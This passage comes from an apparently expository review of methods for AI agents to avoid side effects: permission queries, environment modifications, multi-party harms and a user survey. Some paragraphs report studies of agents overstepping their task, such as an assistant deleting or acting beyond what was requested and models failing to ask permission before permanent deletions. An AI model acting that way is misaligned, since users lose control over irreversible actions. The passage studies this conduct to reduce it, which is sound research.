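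Minimax regret doesn't account for how likely each answer is, so an agent may use its one question to guard against a case that almost never occurs. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured expected regret, giving each feature the same probability of being free. MMRQ-k did better than the greedy method at intermediate probabilities, and the two did about equally well when the probability was close to 1. When the probability was very low, the choice of question hardly mattered, because the user would probably refuse anyway.

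### When the agent knows no safe policy

If the room has no corridor, the agent has no policy that it knows is safe. The later paper by Zhang and colleagues deals with this case. The agent asks about one feature at a time. Using an estimate of the probability that each feature is free to change, it tries to minimise the expected number of questions needed to find a safe policy or prove that none exists.

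Suppose there are two possible routes, one that changes features 1 and 2 and another that changes features 1 and 3. The agent knows that no safe policy exists once each route changes at least one locked feature. This happens if feature 1 is locked, or if features 2 and 3 both are.

The condition for success uses different sets, called irreducible infeasible sets. If all the features in such a set are locked, no safe policy exists even when every other feature is free, but freeing any one of them makes a safe policy possible. The agent can conclude that a safe policy exists once every irreducible infeasible set contains at least one free feature. The example has two of these sets, {1} and {2, 3}, so feature 1 and at least one of features 2 and 3 must be free.

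Both conditions have the form of set cover, a standard problem in computer science. The agent needs either locked features that touch every route or free features that touch every roadblock. Unlike in the standard problem, the agent can only choose which feature to ask about, not whether that feature is locked or free.

Now let feature 1 be free with probability 0.5, and features 2 and 3 with probability 0.6 each. An obvious heuristic is to pick the route most likely to be safe and ask about its most promising feature. The two routes are equally likely to be safe, so the agent starts with feature 2:

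- With probability 0.6, feature 2 is free. The agent asks about feature 1, and either answer settles the matter after two questions.
- With probability 0.4, feature 2 is locked. The agent turns to the other route and asks about feature 3. If that is locked too (probability 0.4), it stops after two questions. If it is free (probability 0.6), the agent also has to ask about feature 1, which makes three.

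The expected number of questions is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3) = 2.24.

Starting with feature 1 is better. If it is locked, which has probability 0.5, both routes are blocked and the search ends after one question. Otherwise the agent asks about feature 2, and asks about feature 3 only if feature 2 is locked. The expected number of questions is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7, which is the lowest possible.

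Zhang and colleagues propose two ways to find such an order without examining every possible sequence of questions. The simpler one scores each feature $\phi$ by the progress that a question about it should make towards both conditions:

$$h(\phi) = p_F(\phi)\,\frac{\text{roadblocks containing } \phi}{\text{all roadblocks}} + p_L(\phi)\,\frac{\text{routes containing } \phi}{\text{all routes}},$$

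where $p_F$ and $p_L$ are the probabilities that the feature is free or locked, and the counts include only roadblocks and routes that earlier answers haven't settled. Feature 1 scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, while features 2 and 3 score 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5 each. The agent therefore starts with feature 1, as it should.

This score gives both conditions equal weight, even when one outcome is far more likely. If the probabilities for features 1, 2 and 3 are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, a safe policy exists only about 17% of the time, so the agent should try to prove that none exists by asking about features 2 and 3. But this score puts feature 1 first and needs 2.71 questions on average. The second method weights each condition by the probability of its outcome and estimates how many questions remain after each possible answer. It starts with feature 2 and needs 2.09 questions on average.

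In simulations on a 6-by-6 grid with walls and 10 to 14 carpets, both methods asked nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy, and the second came slightly closer. With 14 carpets, computing the best strategy took about 41 seconds per question, far longer than either method took. Simpler heuristics did well only for particular probabilities, such as when nearly every carpet was likely to be free.

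For a 10-by-10 grid with 40 carpets, the agent spent five seconds finding as many routes and roadblocks as it could, then chose its question from that incomplete list. The second method again came closest to an ideal agent that knew all the answers in advance. This shortcut is safe because the agent uses the list only to choose a question. Before it moves, it solves the linear program with the permissions it has, so a poor list wastes the user's time but doesn't put the carpets at risk.

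### What the methods assume

Both papers assume that an answer about one feature reveals nothing about the others, which is unlikely to be true of people. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an AI assistant could share in various situations. Their model predicted a person's decisions with 85.1% accuracy from that person's earlier answers and the answers of similar people. Without the person's earlier answers, accuracy was 66.9%. An agent that ignores such patterns will ask more than it needs to. But treating a prediction as permission would be risky, since about one in seven was wrong. It would be safer to use predictions as the probabilities in the 2020 method, where a mistake leads only to extra questions.

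The methods also assume that users answer truthfully and know what they want. A mistaken "no" slows the agent, while a mistaken "yes" lets it cause the side effect the question was meant to prevent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people supervised a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as deleting things, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked about actions outside its task, this group approved 133 of 199 (66.8%). People who had set no rules and reviewed every action approved 40.3% of the actions outside the task.

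The two groups aren't strictly comparable, because people who had chosen "never" or "allow" didn't see those requests. Some approvals were probably sincere as well. All 31 people asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few would mind. Sincerity less easily explains why 17 of 29 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. *Learning to Trust* (2025) describes an agent that estimates its adviser's reliability instead of assuming that the advice is correct. But an agent relying on such an estimate could no longer guarantee that it changes only what the user wants changed.

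A user also has to understand the question. Zhang and colleagues assume that "may I dirty the carpet?" means the same to the person as to the agent, which is reasonable for carpets but less so for software. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software engineering tasks, separates whether users can answer a question from whether the answer would help. Even a clear question may be too coarse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners, who based their permission decisions on scope, risk, the task and the environment, and cared whether an action could be undone. The revertible features from the 2018 paper can express some of these considerations.

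The assumption that the agent has a complete model seems the hardest to remove. The agent identifies relevant features by working out what each route would change, so it can't ask about damage it doesn't foresee. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) drops this assumption. In one of its algorithms, the agent asks a mentor for help at random, with probability $k/T$ at each of $T$ steps, or about $k$ times in total. This needs no list of features, but the agent can no longer pick out the few questions that matter.

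### How language-model agents ask

Agents built on language models usually have no list of features and no linear program, so they have to judge for themselves when to ask. Several recent methods replace the fixed limit of $k$ features with an estimate of whether a question is worth asking. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) weighs the expected gain from a question against the effort it demands of the user. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), the agent asks only if asking has a higher expected value than acting at once. On household planning tasks, this agent satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions.

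Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also explain why an agent shouldn't just ask about whatever it is most uncertain about. In the room with the switch, the agent may have no idea whether box 3 is fragile, but it has no reason to ask because it would never move box 3 anyway. This is the same idea as relevance, except that an agent maximising expected value will sometimes act without permission because it thinks the user probably won't mind. Their agent also asks less when users can easily correct it afterwards. That makes sense when the mistake is a badly worded answer, but a broken vase can't be fixed by correcting the agent.

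Limiting the number of questions seems to do fairly little harm to an agent's performance. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on customer-service tasks and allowed them one to three optional questions each. The limit reduced the burden on users by 36–73%, on a measure that also counts how hard each question is to read and whether it was avoidable. The agents kept 86–94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions.

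Choosing the right questions is harder. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses minimax regret to score how much each missing fact matters to a plan. In one task, an agent plans a blend of sweets without knowing the current prices of two syrups. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but doesn't change the best blend, so not knowing it causes no regret. The price of maltose syrup does change the best blend, so the agent should ask about it. The paper tested four language models on 43 planning tasks. One asked almost no questions and learned almost nothing. The other three uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of similar-sounding facts that didn't. This small preference for relevant facts disappeared on the larger tasks, where the strongest model asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the relevant facts. When the human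 participants replied to a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it.

The timing of a question matters too. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) removed information from tasks and supplied it at different points. When the goal was unclear, explaining it 10% of the way through the task raised the success rate from 0.40 to 0.78, but by 70% of the way through, an explanation no longer helped. Supplying missing rules and limits, which are closer to locked features, still helped late in code-repair tasks. However, these figures measure whether the agent finished its task, and a rule against breaking a vase doesn't help if the agent learns it after breaking the vase. The agent in the 2018 paper avoids this problem by asking before it moves.

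Models may also fail to ask for permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether models ask for permission before steps such as permanently deleting a file, and treats this separately from asking for a missing fact. All ten models asked less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit written rules, they decided correctly whether to act or ask in at least 97% of cases, with both kinds of case weighted equally. This is a good reason to record a user's answers as rules, so that the agent doesn't have to judge the same change again.

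## Listing the changes people may make to the environment

If a rug covers the whole floor, the agent has to cross it even after asking the user what to avoid, but people can protect the rug by laying a sheet over it. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein treat choosing such changes as a problem for two parties with separate aims. The actor (the agent) plans the best way to do its task and knows nothing about side effects. The designer (usually the user) looks for the change to the room that prevents the most damage for the least trouble.

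### The parts of the problem

The table lists the parts of their formulation, with the box-pushing robot as the example. $R_N$ denotes the penalty, as in the 2022 article by Saisubramanian and colleagues.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the room |
|---|---|---|
| $E_0$ | Starting configuration | A map of the room as it is now |
| $\mathcal{E}$ | Possible configurations | The same room without the rug, with the vase in a corner, and so on |
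| $M_a$ | The agent's MDP | The robot's position, whether it is pushing the box, and the time each move takes |
| $\Omega$ | Modification set | The changes the designer is able and willing to make |
| $\Psi(E, \omega)$ | Configuration that results from applying modification $\omega$ to $E$ | The room after someone has covered the rug |
| $C(E, \omega)$ | Cost of applying $\omega$ to $E$ | The trouble of covering the rug |
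| $R_N(\pi, E)$ | Side-effect penalty when the agent follows policy $\pi$ in $E$ | How much the user minds the damage |
| $\delta_A$ | Slack | How much longer the delivery may take |
| $\delta_D$ | Tolerance | How much damage the user will put up with |

The robot never learns the penalties, and the designer never sees the robot's MDP. They share a configuration file, such as a map, and the robot gives the designer sample runs of its current plan. The designer uses these runs to work out what the robot will damage, so the user doesn't need to know how the robot works inside.

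A modification can be a sequence of actions. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein give the example of moving a table and then removing the rug. The order can matter, since someone has to lift a vase off a rug before rolling the rug up. The modification set is finite because people may refuse to change a room drastically. Changing nothing is always an option and has zero cost. In the box-pushing experiments, the set had 24 entries, including covering the rug, removing it, moving the vase to a corner, and blocking access to the area around the rug and vase.

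The designer looks for a modification only if the robot's current plan has a penalty above $\delta_D$. If a change to the room lengthens the delivery by more than the slack allows, the robot reports that it has no acceptable plan and the designer undoes the change.

### What a modification is worth

The designer compares modifications by their utility, which is the reduction in penalty minus the cost of the change:

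$$U_\pi(\omega) = \big[R_N(\pi, E) - R_N(\pi, \Psi(E,\omega))\big] - C(E,\omega).$$

The same policy $\pi$ appears in both penalty terms, so the designer assumes that the robot will keep to its route after the change. That assumption is correct for a sheet over the rug, since the robot's model contains neither the sheet nor the rug.

The following room is an illustration, but its unit costs and penalties come from the box-pushing experiments. Suppose the robot dirties 3 cells of a 10-cell rug by crossing them and also knocks over a vase, which breaks. The penalty is 5 for each dirty cell and 5 for the broken vase, for a total of 20. To keep the sums simple, the example assumes that the robot never slips off its route.

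- Removing the rug costs 0.4 per cell, or 4 in total. It prevents a penalty of 15, so its utility is 15 − 4 = 11.
- Covering the rug with a protective sheet costs 0.2 per cell, or 2 in total. Its utility is 15 − 2 = 13.
- Moving the vase costs 1 and prevents a penalty of 5, so its utility is 4.
- Covering the rug and moving the vase, as a single entry, costs 3 and prevents the whole penalty of 20. Its utility is 17.

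What the designer chooses depends on which of these are on the list. The next table assumes a tolerance of zero.

| Entries on the list, besides changing nothing | Choice | Utility | Penalty that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the vase | Move the vase | 4 | 15 (dirty rug) |
| Remove the rug; cover the rug; move the vase | Cover the rug | 13 | 5 (broken vase) |
| The same three, and "cover the rug and move the vase" | Cover the rug and move the vase | 17 | 0 |

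The second list could easily mislead the person who writes it. It contains a remedy for the rug and a remedy for the vase, yet the vase still breaks, because the designer applies each modification to the original room and keeps only one. Anyone who wants both remedies has to list them together as one entry.

*Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by letting the designer choose any subset of the listed changes and adding up their costs. But the method has to search more combinations. Six possible barriers in a restaurant give 64 subsets, and 24 changes would give almost 17 million.

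Slack matters once a modification changes the robot's route. Suppose the list also contains a barrier that keeps the robot away from both the rug and the vase. The barrier is 4 cells long and costs 0.2 per cell, or 0.8 in total. It prevents a penalty of 20, so its utility is 19.2, the highest on the list. But the robot has to go around it, which increases the delivery time from 20 units to 26. If the slack is less than 6, the robot has no acceptable plan and the designer has to remove the barrier.

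With a slack of 6 or more, the designer would choose the barrier over the sheet and the moved vase. The barrier improves their utility by 2.2 but makes every delivery 6 units slower. The designer would accept this seemingly poor trade because their utility doesn't include the delay. They can use up all the slack for a very small gain, so a user who sets a generous slack should be ready to lose all of it.

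### How the list sets priorities

The total penalty can be split by type of damage, with one term for the rug and another for the vase. Suppose that no entry on the list affects what happens to the vase. The vase term is then the same before and after every modification, and it cancels:

$$R_{\text{vase}}(\pi, E) - R_{\text{vase}}(\pi, \Psi(E,\omega)) = 0 \quad \text{for every } \omega \in \Omega.$$

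The size of the vase penalty therefore doesn't affect the choice. If the list holds only the two remedies for the rug, covering the rug has a utility of 13 and removing it has a utility of 11. Raising the penalty for breaking the vase from 5 to 500 doesn't change either utility, so the designer still covers the rug, and a penalty of 500 remains. Lowering the tolerance doesn't help either, because the designer tries every entry on the list without finding one that saves the vase.

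Saisubramanian and colleagues present the user's control over priorities as an advantage. In the 2021 paper, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein add that the user typically bases the list on the side effects they want to reduce. Leaving a change off the list therefore has the same effect as deciding that the side effect it would prevent doesn't matter, even if the user never decided that. The vase breaks whether the owner doesn't care about it, forgot about it, or can't reach the shelf where it would be safe.

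Users can also express a preference by giving an entry a high cost. An owner who loves the rug could list its removal at a cost of 30 instead of 4. The designer would then leave the rug in place when the damage is 15, but would remove it if a heavier robot would cause damage of 60 and no lower-cost remedy was available. Leaving the entry out is like setting an infinite cost, since the designer will then never remove the rug, however great the damage. This is the right choice for changes the user would never accept. For changes that are merely unpleasant, a high cost seems better because it records how strong the objection is.

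Tolerance expresses priorities much less precisely, because it is a single limit on the total penalty. With a tolerance of 5, a designer who has covered the rug can stop there and accept the broken vase, but would accept one dirty cell of rug just as readily. A designer who minds breakage more than dirt has to express that through the penalties or the list of permitted changes.

A person can write a short whitelist quickly and fairly safely, because gaps in it mostly make the agent too cautious. A short modification set is riskier because it prevents only the damage its writer thought of, and any other damage continues.

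A change made to prevent one side effect can also prevent an omitted one by luck. For example, a barrier installed to protect the rug may lead the robot to take a new route that also misses the vase. But the new route could just as well pass a lamp that was not in danger before.

### Costs, skills and fixed tasks

The utility formula subtracts a cost from a penalty, so Saisubramanian and Zilberstein assume that both are in the same unit. This assumption is demanding because a person has to decide how many dirty cells of rug are worth an afternoon of moving furniture.

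Saisubramanian and colleagues avoid this kind of subtraction when the agent itself learns to prevent side effects. They rank the agent's task first, partly because the task and the side effects may be measured in different units, such as the time taken to push a box and the cost of cleaning a rug. Ranking would work less well for the designer. The owner would have to empty the room to save one cell of rug if preventing damage always came first, and would never change anything if avoiding effort did. The designer therefore needs to know how much effort it is worth to prevent a given amount of damage, which only the user can decide.

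In the illustrated room, the owner could be wrong about the rate by a factor of four without choosing badly. Suppose that every change is really $k$ times as costly as the listed figure. Covering the rug and moving the vase together remain the best choice until $k$ reaches 5, when moving the vase costs as much as it saves. From there until $k$ reaches 7.5, the designer should only cover the rug, and beyond that they should leave the room alone. The margin is this wide mostly because the experiments set low costs for changes, with a sheet costing 0.2 per cell and dirt having a penalty of 5. The choice would be much more sensitive to a wrong rate in a room where the costs and penalties were close.

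#### Spreading the cost over many runs

Laying a sheet takes effort once, but the sheet protects the rug every time the robot passes. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein therefore let the designer spread that effort over repeated runs. Suppose the owner cleans the rug after each delivery and minds the dirt only slightly, at 0.5 per cell. The penalty for one delivery is 1.5, which doesn't justify laying a sheet at an effort of 2. Spread over ten deliveries, the effort is only 0.2 per delivery, so the sheet is clearly worthwhile.

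Spreading the effort of moving an object over several runs works only if the damage would recur in each run. A vase breaks only once, so an owner who spread the effort of moving it over ten runs, but counted a penalty of 5 for each run, would be counting ten broken vases. The same applies to a permanent stain.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested how the number of runs affects the choice of changes, although their aim was to make a robot's behaviour less puzzling to onlookers. In their restaurant example, a robot waiter can't pass between two tables and has to go around them. Customers don't know this and expect it to take the direct path. The designer can put up barriers that make the obstruction obvious, and chooses them to minimise a weighted sum of the customers' surprise, the one-time cost of the barriers and the length of the robot's route. The best choice was no barriers when the robot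 served each customer only once, and two barriers when it might serve a customer up to ten times.

More runs don't always make a change more worthwhile. In another of their test problems, with trucks and drivers, the available changes made the robot's plans longer. The designer chose some of these changes for a single run but none for 50 runs. In the model, people gradually stop noticing odd behaviour, and each repetition counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Over 50 runs, the odd behaviour therefore adds up to only about ten times the surprise of the first run, while the robot makes the extra moves every time.

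The comparison with side effects is imperfect, because a rug gets just as dirty on the fiftieth run even if its owner has stopped noticing. But it suggests treating a sheet and a barrier differently. Apart from wear, the sheet takes effort only once, while a barrier that forces a detour slows the robot on every run. Spreading the effort of building the barrier over many runs hides that difference.

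#### Who can make the change

An entry is useful only if the designer can carry it out. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that some changes require particular skills, but they don't model those skills and assume the list already suits the person who will use it. For someone with a bad back, "remove the rug" should either be left off the list or include the price of hiring a helper. One person writing a list for their own living room can do this easily enough, but it would be harder for a manufacturer that ships the same list to every customer. Software that wrote lists automatically would need a model of what each user can do.

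#### What the list may not change

No modification may change where the robot starts or where it must finish. This prevents the designer from solving the problem by giving the robot a different task. It also rules out some sensible solutions. If the box could stand two metres to the left of its destination without bothering anyone, moving the destination might avoid both the rug and the vase. The designer can't list that as a modification, so the user would have to give the robot a new task. Kulkarni and colleagues do allow modifications that change the starting point, the goal and even the robot.

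The formulation also assumes that the robot repeats one task. A sheet that protects the rug from boxes could jam a robot vacuum cleaner, and a vase in the corner may be at risk when another robot needs to reach the socket behind it. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that a permanent change may interfere with later tasks or cause new side effects, and that even a temporary change may hinder other agents, but their designer doesn't account for either problem. In a house with several robots, the cost of each listed change would have to include the trouble it causes the others, which is difficult to estimate in advance.

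### When someone else suffers the harm

In the dirty rug example, the designer is also the person harmed by the side effect. The penalty in the formula depends on the user's own tolerance, so harm to anyone else counts only as far as the user cares about it. For example, when the self-driving car in the survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues splashes pedestrians, its passenger may see nothing that needs fixing, because they stay dry and arrive early.

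Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, start from this difficulty. They quote a remark from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." They point out that an effect can also be good for one party and bad for another. Their agent therefore gives a separate weight to each party its actions affect. When it finishes its task in state $s'$, it receives

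$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma \sum_i \alpha_i\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^{(i)}(s')\big],$$

where $r_1$ is its own reward for the final step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $V^{(i)}(s')$ is how well party $i$ can expect to do from that state onwards. The weights $\alpha_i$ determine how much each party counts. In an alternative version, the agent considers only the party who would be worst off.

Their weights belong to the agent, but a designer could use the same idea. In the illustrated room, the vase might belong to the person writing the list and the rug to a flatmate. If the writer gives the flatmate's rug no weight, moving the vase has a utility of 4, while moving the vase and covering the rug has a utility of 5 − 3 = 2. The writer would therefore permit only moving the vase, and the robot would dirty the rug. If the flatmate's penalty has weight $w$, the utility of doing both rises to $2 + 15w$.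 This exceeds 4 once $w$ is above about 0.13, so a small weight is enough to save the rug.

However, the weights matter only if the list contains a remedy for the rug. If "move the vase" is the only entry, the flatmate's penalty cancels out of every comparison, whatever its weight, as the vase's penalty did earlier. A rule that protects the worst-off party has the same limitation. On the list with three separate entries, that rule would select the sheet, since it leaves a penalty of 5 for the writer instead of 15 for the flatmate. The writer would then have paid for the sheet and still lost the vase, so they might well leave the sheet off the list.

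#### Roads and pavements

Public places separate these roles further. In the driving experiments by Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, the authorities that manage the roads are the designers. The passengers feel the potholes. For $K$ cars, the authority adds up the reductions in penalty and subtracts the cost once:

$$U(\omega) = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[R_N(\pi_i, E) - R_N(\pi_i, \Psi(E,\omega))\big] - C(E,\omega).$$

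The authority can fill a pothole for 2 units or lower the speed limit for 0.5 units per pothole in the zone. Driving fast through a deep pothole has a penalty of 5. For one car and one deep pothole, filling the pothole has a utility of 3 and lowering the speed limit has a utility of 4.5. For 100 cars, the utilities are 498 and 499.5.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein suggest lowering the speed limit on a quiet road and filling the potholes on a busy one. This is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the formula with these costs. Lowering the limit stays 1.5 ahead of filling the potholes however many cars there are, because the authority's utility leaves out the delay to drivers.

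The drivers' slack can still change the result. A square driven slowly counts as 2 instead of 1, so a car with a slack of 25% can spend at most a quarter of its usual route in the slow zone. The designer has to keep every car within its slack, so the authority has to fill the potholes after all if even one car would exceed it. This becomes more likely as the number of cars grows. Delays within the slack don't affect the decision, however many drivers have them.

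Adding up the penalties can also hide an increase for one person. If a change spares ten passengers one jolt each but gives another passenger two jolts, the sum falls, and the formula would count the change as an improvement.

Sometimes the people affected have no control over any list. On 31 August 2026, a cluster of Coco delivery robots blocked a pavement in Chicago, ABC7 Los Angeles reported in *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Coco apologised and said that a deployment error had made several robots reroute at once as they left their station. CBS News reported in *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) that residents were frustrated with robots obstructing places pedestrians need. This may have been more a malfunction than a side effect in the strict sense. But the company could have moved the station and the city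 could have changed the pavement, while the pedestrians could do little except complain.

#### Several people in one home

Members of a household may also have conflicting priorities, and *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) suggests that a robot serving several of them would need some hierarchy of control or ownership. The paper also considers a caregiver or doctor who specifies values meant to protect the user, and calls the choice between these values and the user's own preferences a genuine ethical problem. A daughter who writes the modification set for her father's flat might list removing the rug at a cost of 4, based on the work involved. If her father is fond of the rug, the true cost is higher, but the listed cost reflects his fondness only if she includes it.

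*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) classifies a robot as misaligned when its behaviour violates the values of the people it affects, even if its user meant no harm. By this definition, the robot can be misaligned when the father loses his rug, even though his daughter means well.

Even if a household agreed on its priorities, its robot might not follow them. In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested ten vision-language models, of a kind researchers use to plan household robots' actions, on 8,707 scenes in which people's values conflict. By default, the models tended to favour safety and people's routines over privacy. When a prompt told them to prioritise a value that conflicted with these defaults, they chose the wrong action about 80% of the time. Language models wrote the scenes and the reactions of the people in them, so the results may not carry over exactly to real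 homes. Still, the results are a good reason to make physical changes. A closed bedroom door protects privacy from a robot that can't open doors, however its model ranks privacy, but someone has to include closing the door in the list of changes.

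## How long the list should be and what people will accept

A household that wants to protect its rug and vase could list every change it can think of. A longer list is more likely to include a change that removes the harm, but it also gives the designer more to test. As the list grows, it starts to include changes that nobody in the house would agree to make.

### How quickly the list grows

Suppose each entry has a 30% chance of preventing a given kind of damage, independently of the others. A list of three entries then has a 66% chance of including at least one that works, and a list of ten has a 97% chance. An eleventh entry adds less than one percentage point. Real entries overlap, so the gains probably shrink even faster. For example, covering the rug and removing it both protect the rug but not the vase.

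The designer keeps only one entry, so a household with two kinds of damage needs an entry that deals with both. If every combination of $n$ separate changes gets its own entry, the list has $2^n$ entries, including the one that changes nothing.

| Separate changes | Bundles of at most two changes | All bundles |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 16 |
| 10 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 24 | 301 | 16,777,216 |

These figures ignore the order of the changes. If order matters, ten changes give almost ten million possible sequences. But some combinations make no sense, such as removing a rug and then covering it.

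The agent has to plan its task again for every entry the designer tests, so computing time grows with the length of the list. In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's driving simulations with 300 cars, searching a list of eight entries took about 752 seconds on average, or at least 94 seconds per entry. Their map had four zones, and in each one the road authority could in principle lower the speed limit, fill the shallow potholes or fill the deep ones. Those 12 changes can be combined into 4,096 bundles, which would take about four and a half days to test at the same rate. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein avoided this by choosing the eight entries by hand. A faster computer would shorten the search, but someone would still have to decide which bundles drivers and taxpayers would accept.

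Much of this search is unnecessary. If two changes protect different things and neither alters the agent's route, their benefits and drawbacks add up. In the illustrated room, covering the rug had a utility of 13 and moving the vase had a utility of 4, so doing both had a utility of 17. The designer can therefore pick the best remedy for each kind of damage separately and combine them. With three kinds of damage and two remedies for each, the designer assesses six changes and one bundle instead of 64 bundles. Changes need testing together only if they affect each other, as when a barrier sends the robot past a lamp. Of the 24 entries in the box-pushing simulations, only those that blocked access to the rug and vase could alter the robot's route.

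### Rooms that people have already arranged

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein give a reason to limit the list besides computing time. They assume a finite list because the surroundings are generally already optimised for the user and the agent's task, and the user may not want to change them drastically. This supports leaving drastic changes off the list more than it supports making the list finite, since a list of 16,777,216 entries is also finite.

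The premise comes from Shah and colleagues. In their example, Alice has been walking around a room with a fragile vase in the middle. She asks a robot to go to the purple door and forgets to mention the vase. The robot finds the vase unbroken. Relatively few ways of walking around the room would have left it intact, so the robot can infer that Alice was taking care not to break it.

The evidence gets stronger the longer Alice has lived there. Suppose she has two equally short routes and one of them would break the vase. If she didn't care, she would choose at random. The vase would survive one crossing half the time, but it would survive ten crossings only about once in a thousand. Shah and colleagues generalise this by adding up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the present room:

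$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta).$$

Here $s_0$ is the state of the room when the robot finds it, $\tau$ is a possible sequence of earlier states and actions, and $\theta$ contains the weights that Alice might give to vases, carpets and so on. The robot looks for the weights that make the room's present state most probable, and adds the resulting reward to the one it was given.

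In a small simulated room, this was enough to keep the vase intact. With the same method, the robot could also recognise changes that Alice would welcome. In another test, a toy train would stop unless someone gave it a new battery every ten steps. The robot found one battery gone and the train still running, inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and delivered the remaining battery. Under two methods that penalise change, the robot let the train stop when the task reward didn't include keeping it running.

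The state of a room is weaker evidence about things that nobody had occasion to disturb. When the vase stood far from Alice's route but on the robot's, and the robot knew where Alice had started, the method gave the vase almost no weight and the robot broke it. The evidence also depends on whether the room keeps traces of what people did. In the first test, the carpets would have looked the same whether or not Alice had walked on them. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a later paper on learning rewards, describes a carpet that does show wear. If that carpet is pristine and a paved path leads to the same place, people have probably been avoiding the carpet on purpose.

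The premise matters to the length of a modification list because it implies that a drastic change will probably undo more of what the owner has arranged than a small one. It doesn't imply that every change makes the owner worse off. Most people arranged their homes before they owned a robot, so the rooms suit people who can step over a cable. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein go further than Shah and colleagues by adding that the surroundings also suit the agent's task. People also never quite finish arranging things. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) models a person who gradually improves a Minecraft world before an AI arrives, and who would tend to go on improving it if the AI never came. Some changes on a list may therefore be ones the owner already meant to make.

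### What people said they would do

To find out whether users would accept such changes, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein recruited 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. These people first answered questions about their English and their familiarity with AI. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein then invited 300 of them to the main survey, all over 30, because earlier research suggested that this group was less likely to game the system. After discarding incomplete responses and any that took less than a minute, they had 180 valid responses for each of two domains. (Saisubramanian (2021), in *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, gives the number as 183.)

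In the first domain, a household robot sprayed water on the wall while cleaning the floor, and the proposed change was a protective sheet. In the second, a self-driving car drove fast through potholes or braked hard at stop signs. The proposed change was a sensor that detects potholes and limits the car's speed.

| | Household robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the side effect | 76.66% | 87.77% (bumpy ride); 57.22% (hard braking) |
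| Mean tolerance score from 1 to 5, with 95% confidence interval | 3.06 ± 0.197 | 3.17 ± 0.166 |
| Tolerance score of 3 or more | 66.11% | 75% |
| Trust unaffected | 52.22% | 50.55% |
| Trust may fall if the side effect continues | 34.44% | 42.78% |
| Would make the change | 74.45% | 92.5% |
| Would also pay for it | 64.39% of those willing ($10) | 62.04%, base not stated ($50) |

The respondents not counted in the trust figures, about 13% for the robot and 7% for the car, presumably chose the remaining option, that they did not trust the system to be capable.

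For the robot, about 47.9% of all respondents (0.7445 × 0.6439) would both put up the sheet and pay for it. The share for the car is less clear because it depends on whom the 62.04% covers. It is about 57.4% (0.925 × 0.6204) if that figure covers only people who would install the sensor, and could be as high as 62% if it covers everyone. The first reading is more likely, because no whole number of people out of 180 gives 62.04%, while 103 out of 166 comes very close, and 166 is about 92% of 180. The 92.5% is also slightly odd, since 92.5% of 180 is 166.5 people.

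Roughly half the respondents would pay for one cheap change, which is encouraging for a short list. But the survey doesn't show how long a list should be, because it offered only one change in each domain. If 74.45% of people would accept each of three changes, the share who would accept all three could be anywhere from 23% to 74%, depending on whether the same people refuse each time.

A designer who set the tolerance by asking people "would you tolerate this?" would probably set it too high. The share of respondents who said they would tolerate the wet wall and the share who said they would put up a sheet add up to 151%, so at least 51% must have said both. In the formal model, a designer whose tolerance covers the damage does not change the room. These respondents seem to have meant something weaker, that they could live with the damage but would rather not.

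A more basic problem with the car survey is that a sensor limiting the car's speed changes the agent, not its environment. The owner also buys the sensor, whereas in the driving simulations the road authority makes the changes. The 92.5% is therefore very weak evidence of whether people would accept lower speed limits or roadworks. Even for the sheet, clicking "willing" takes no effort, and respondents didn't have to live with a plastic-covered wall for six months. Saisubramanian calls feedback the simplest form of interaction with the system, and the published percentages don't show how many people would rather correct the robot than cover the wall.

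### What households did

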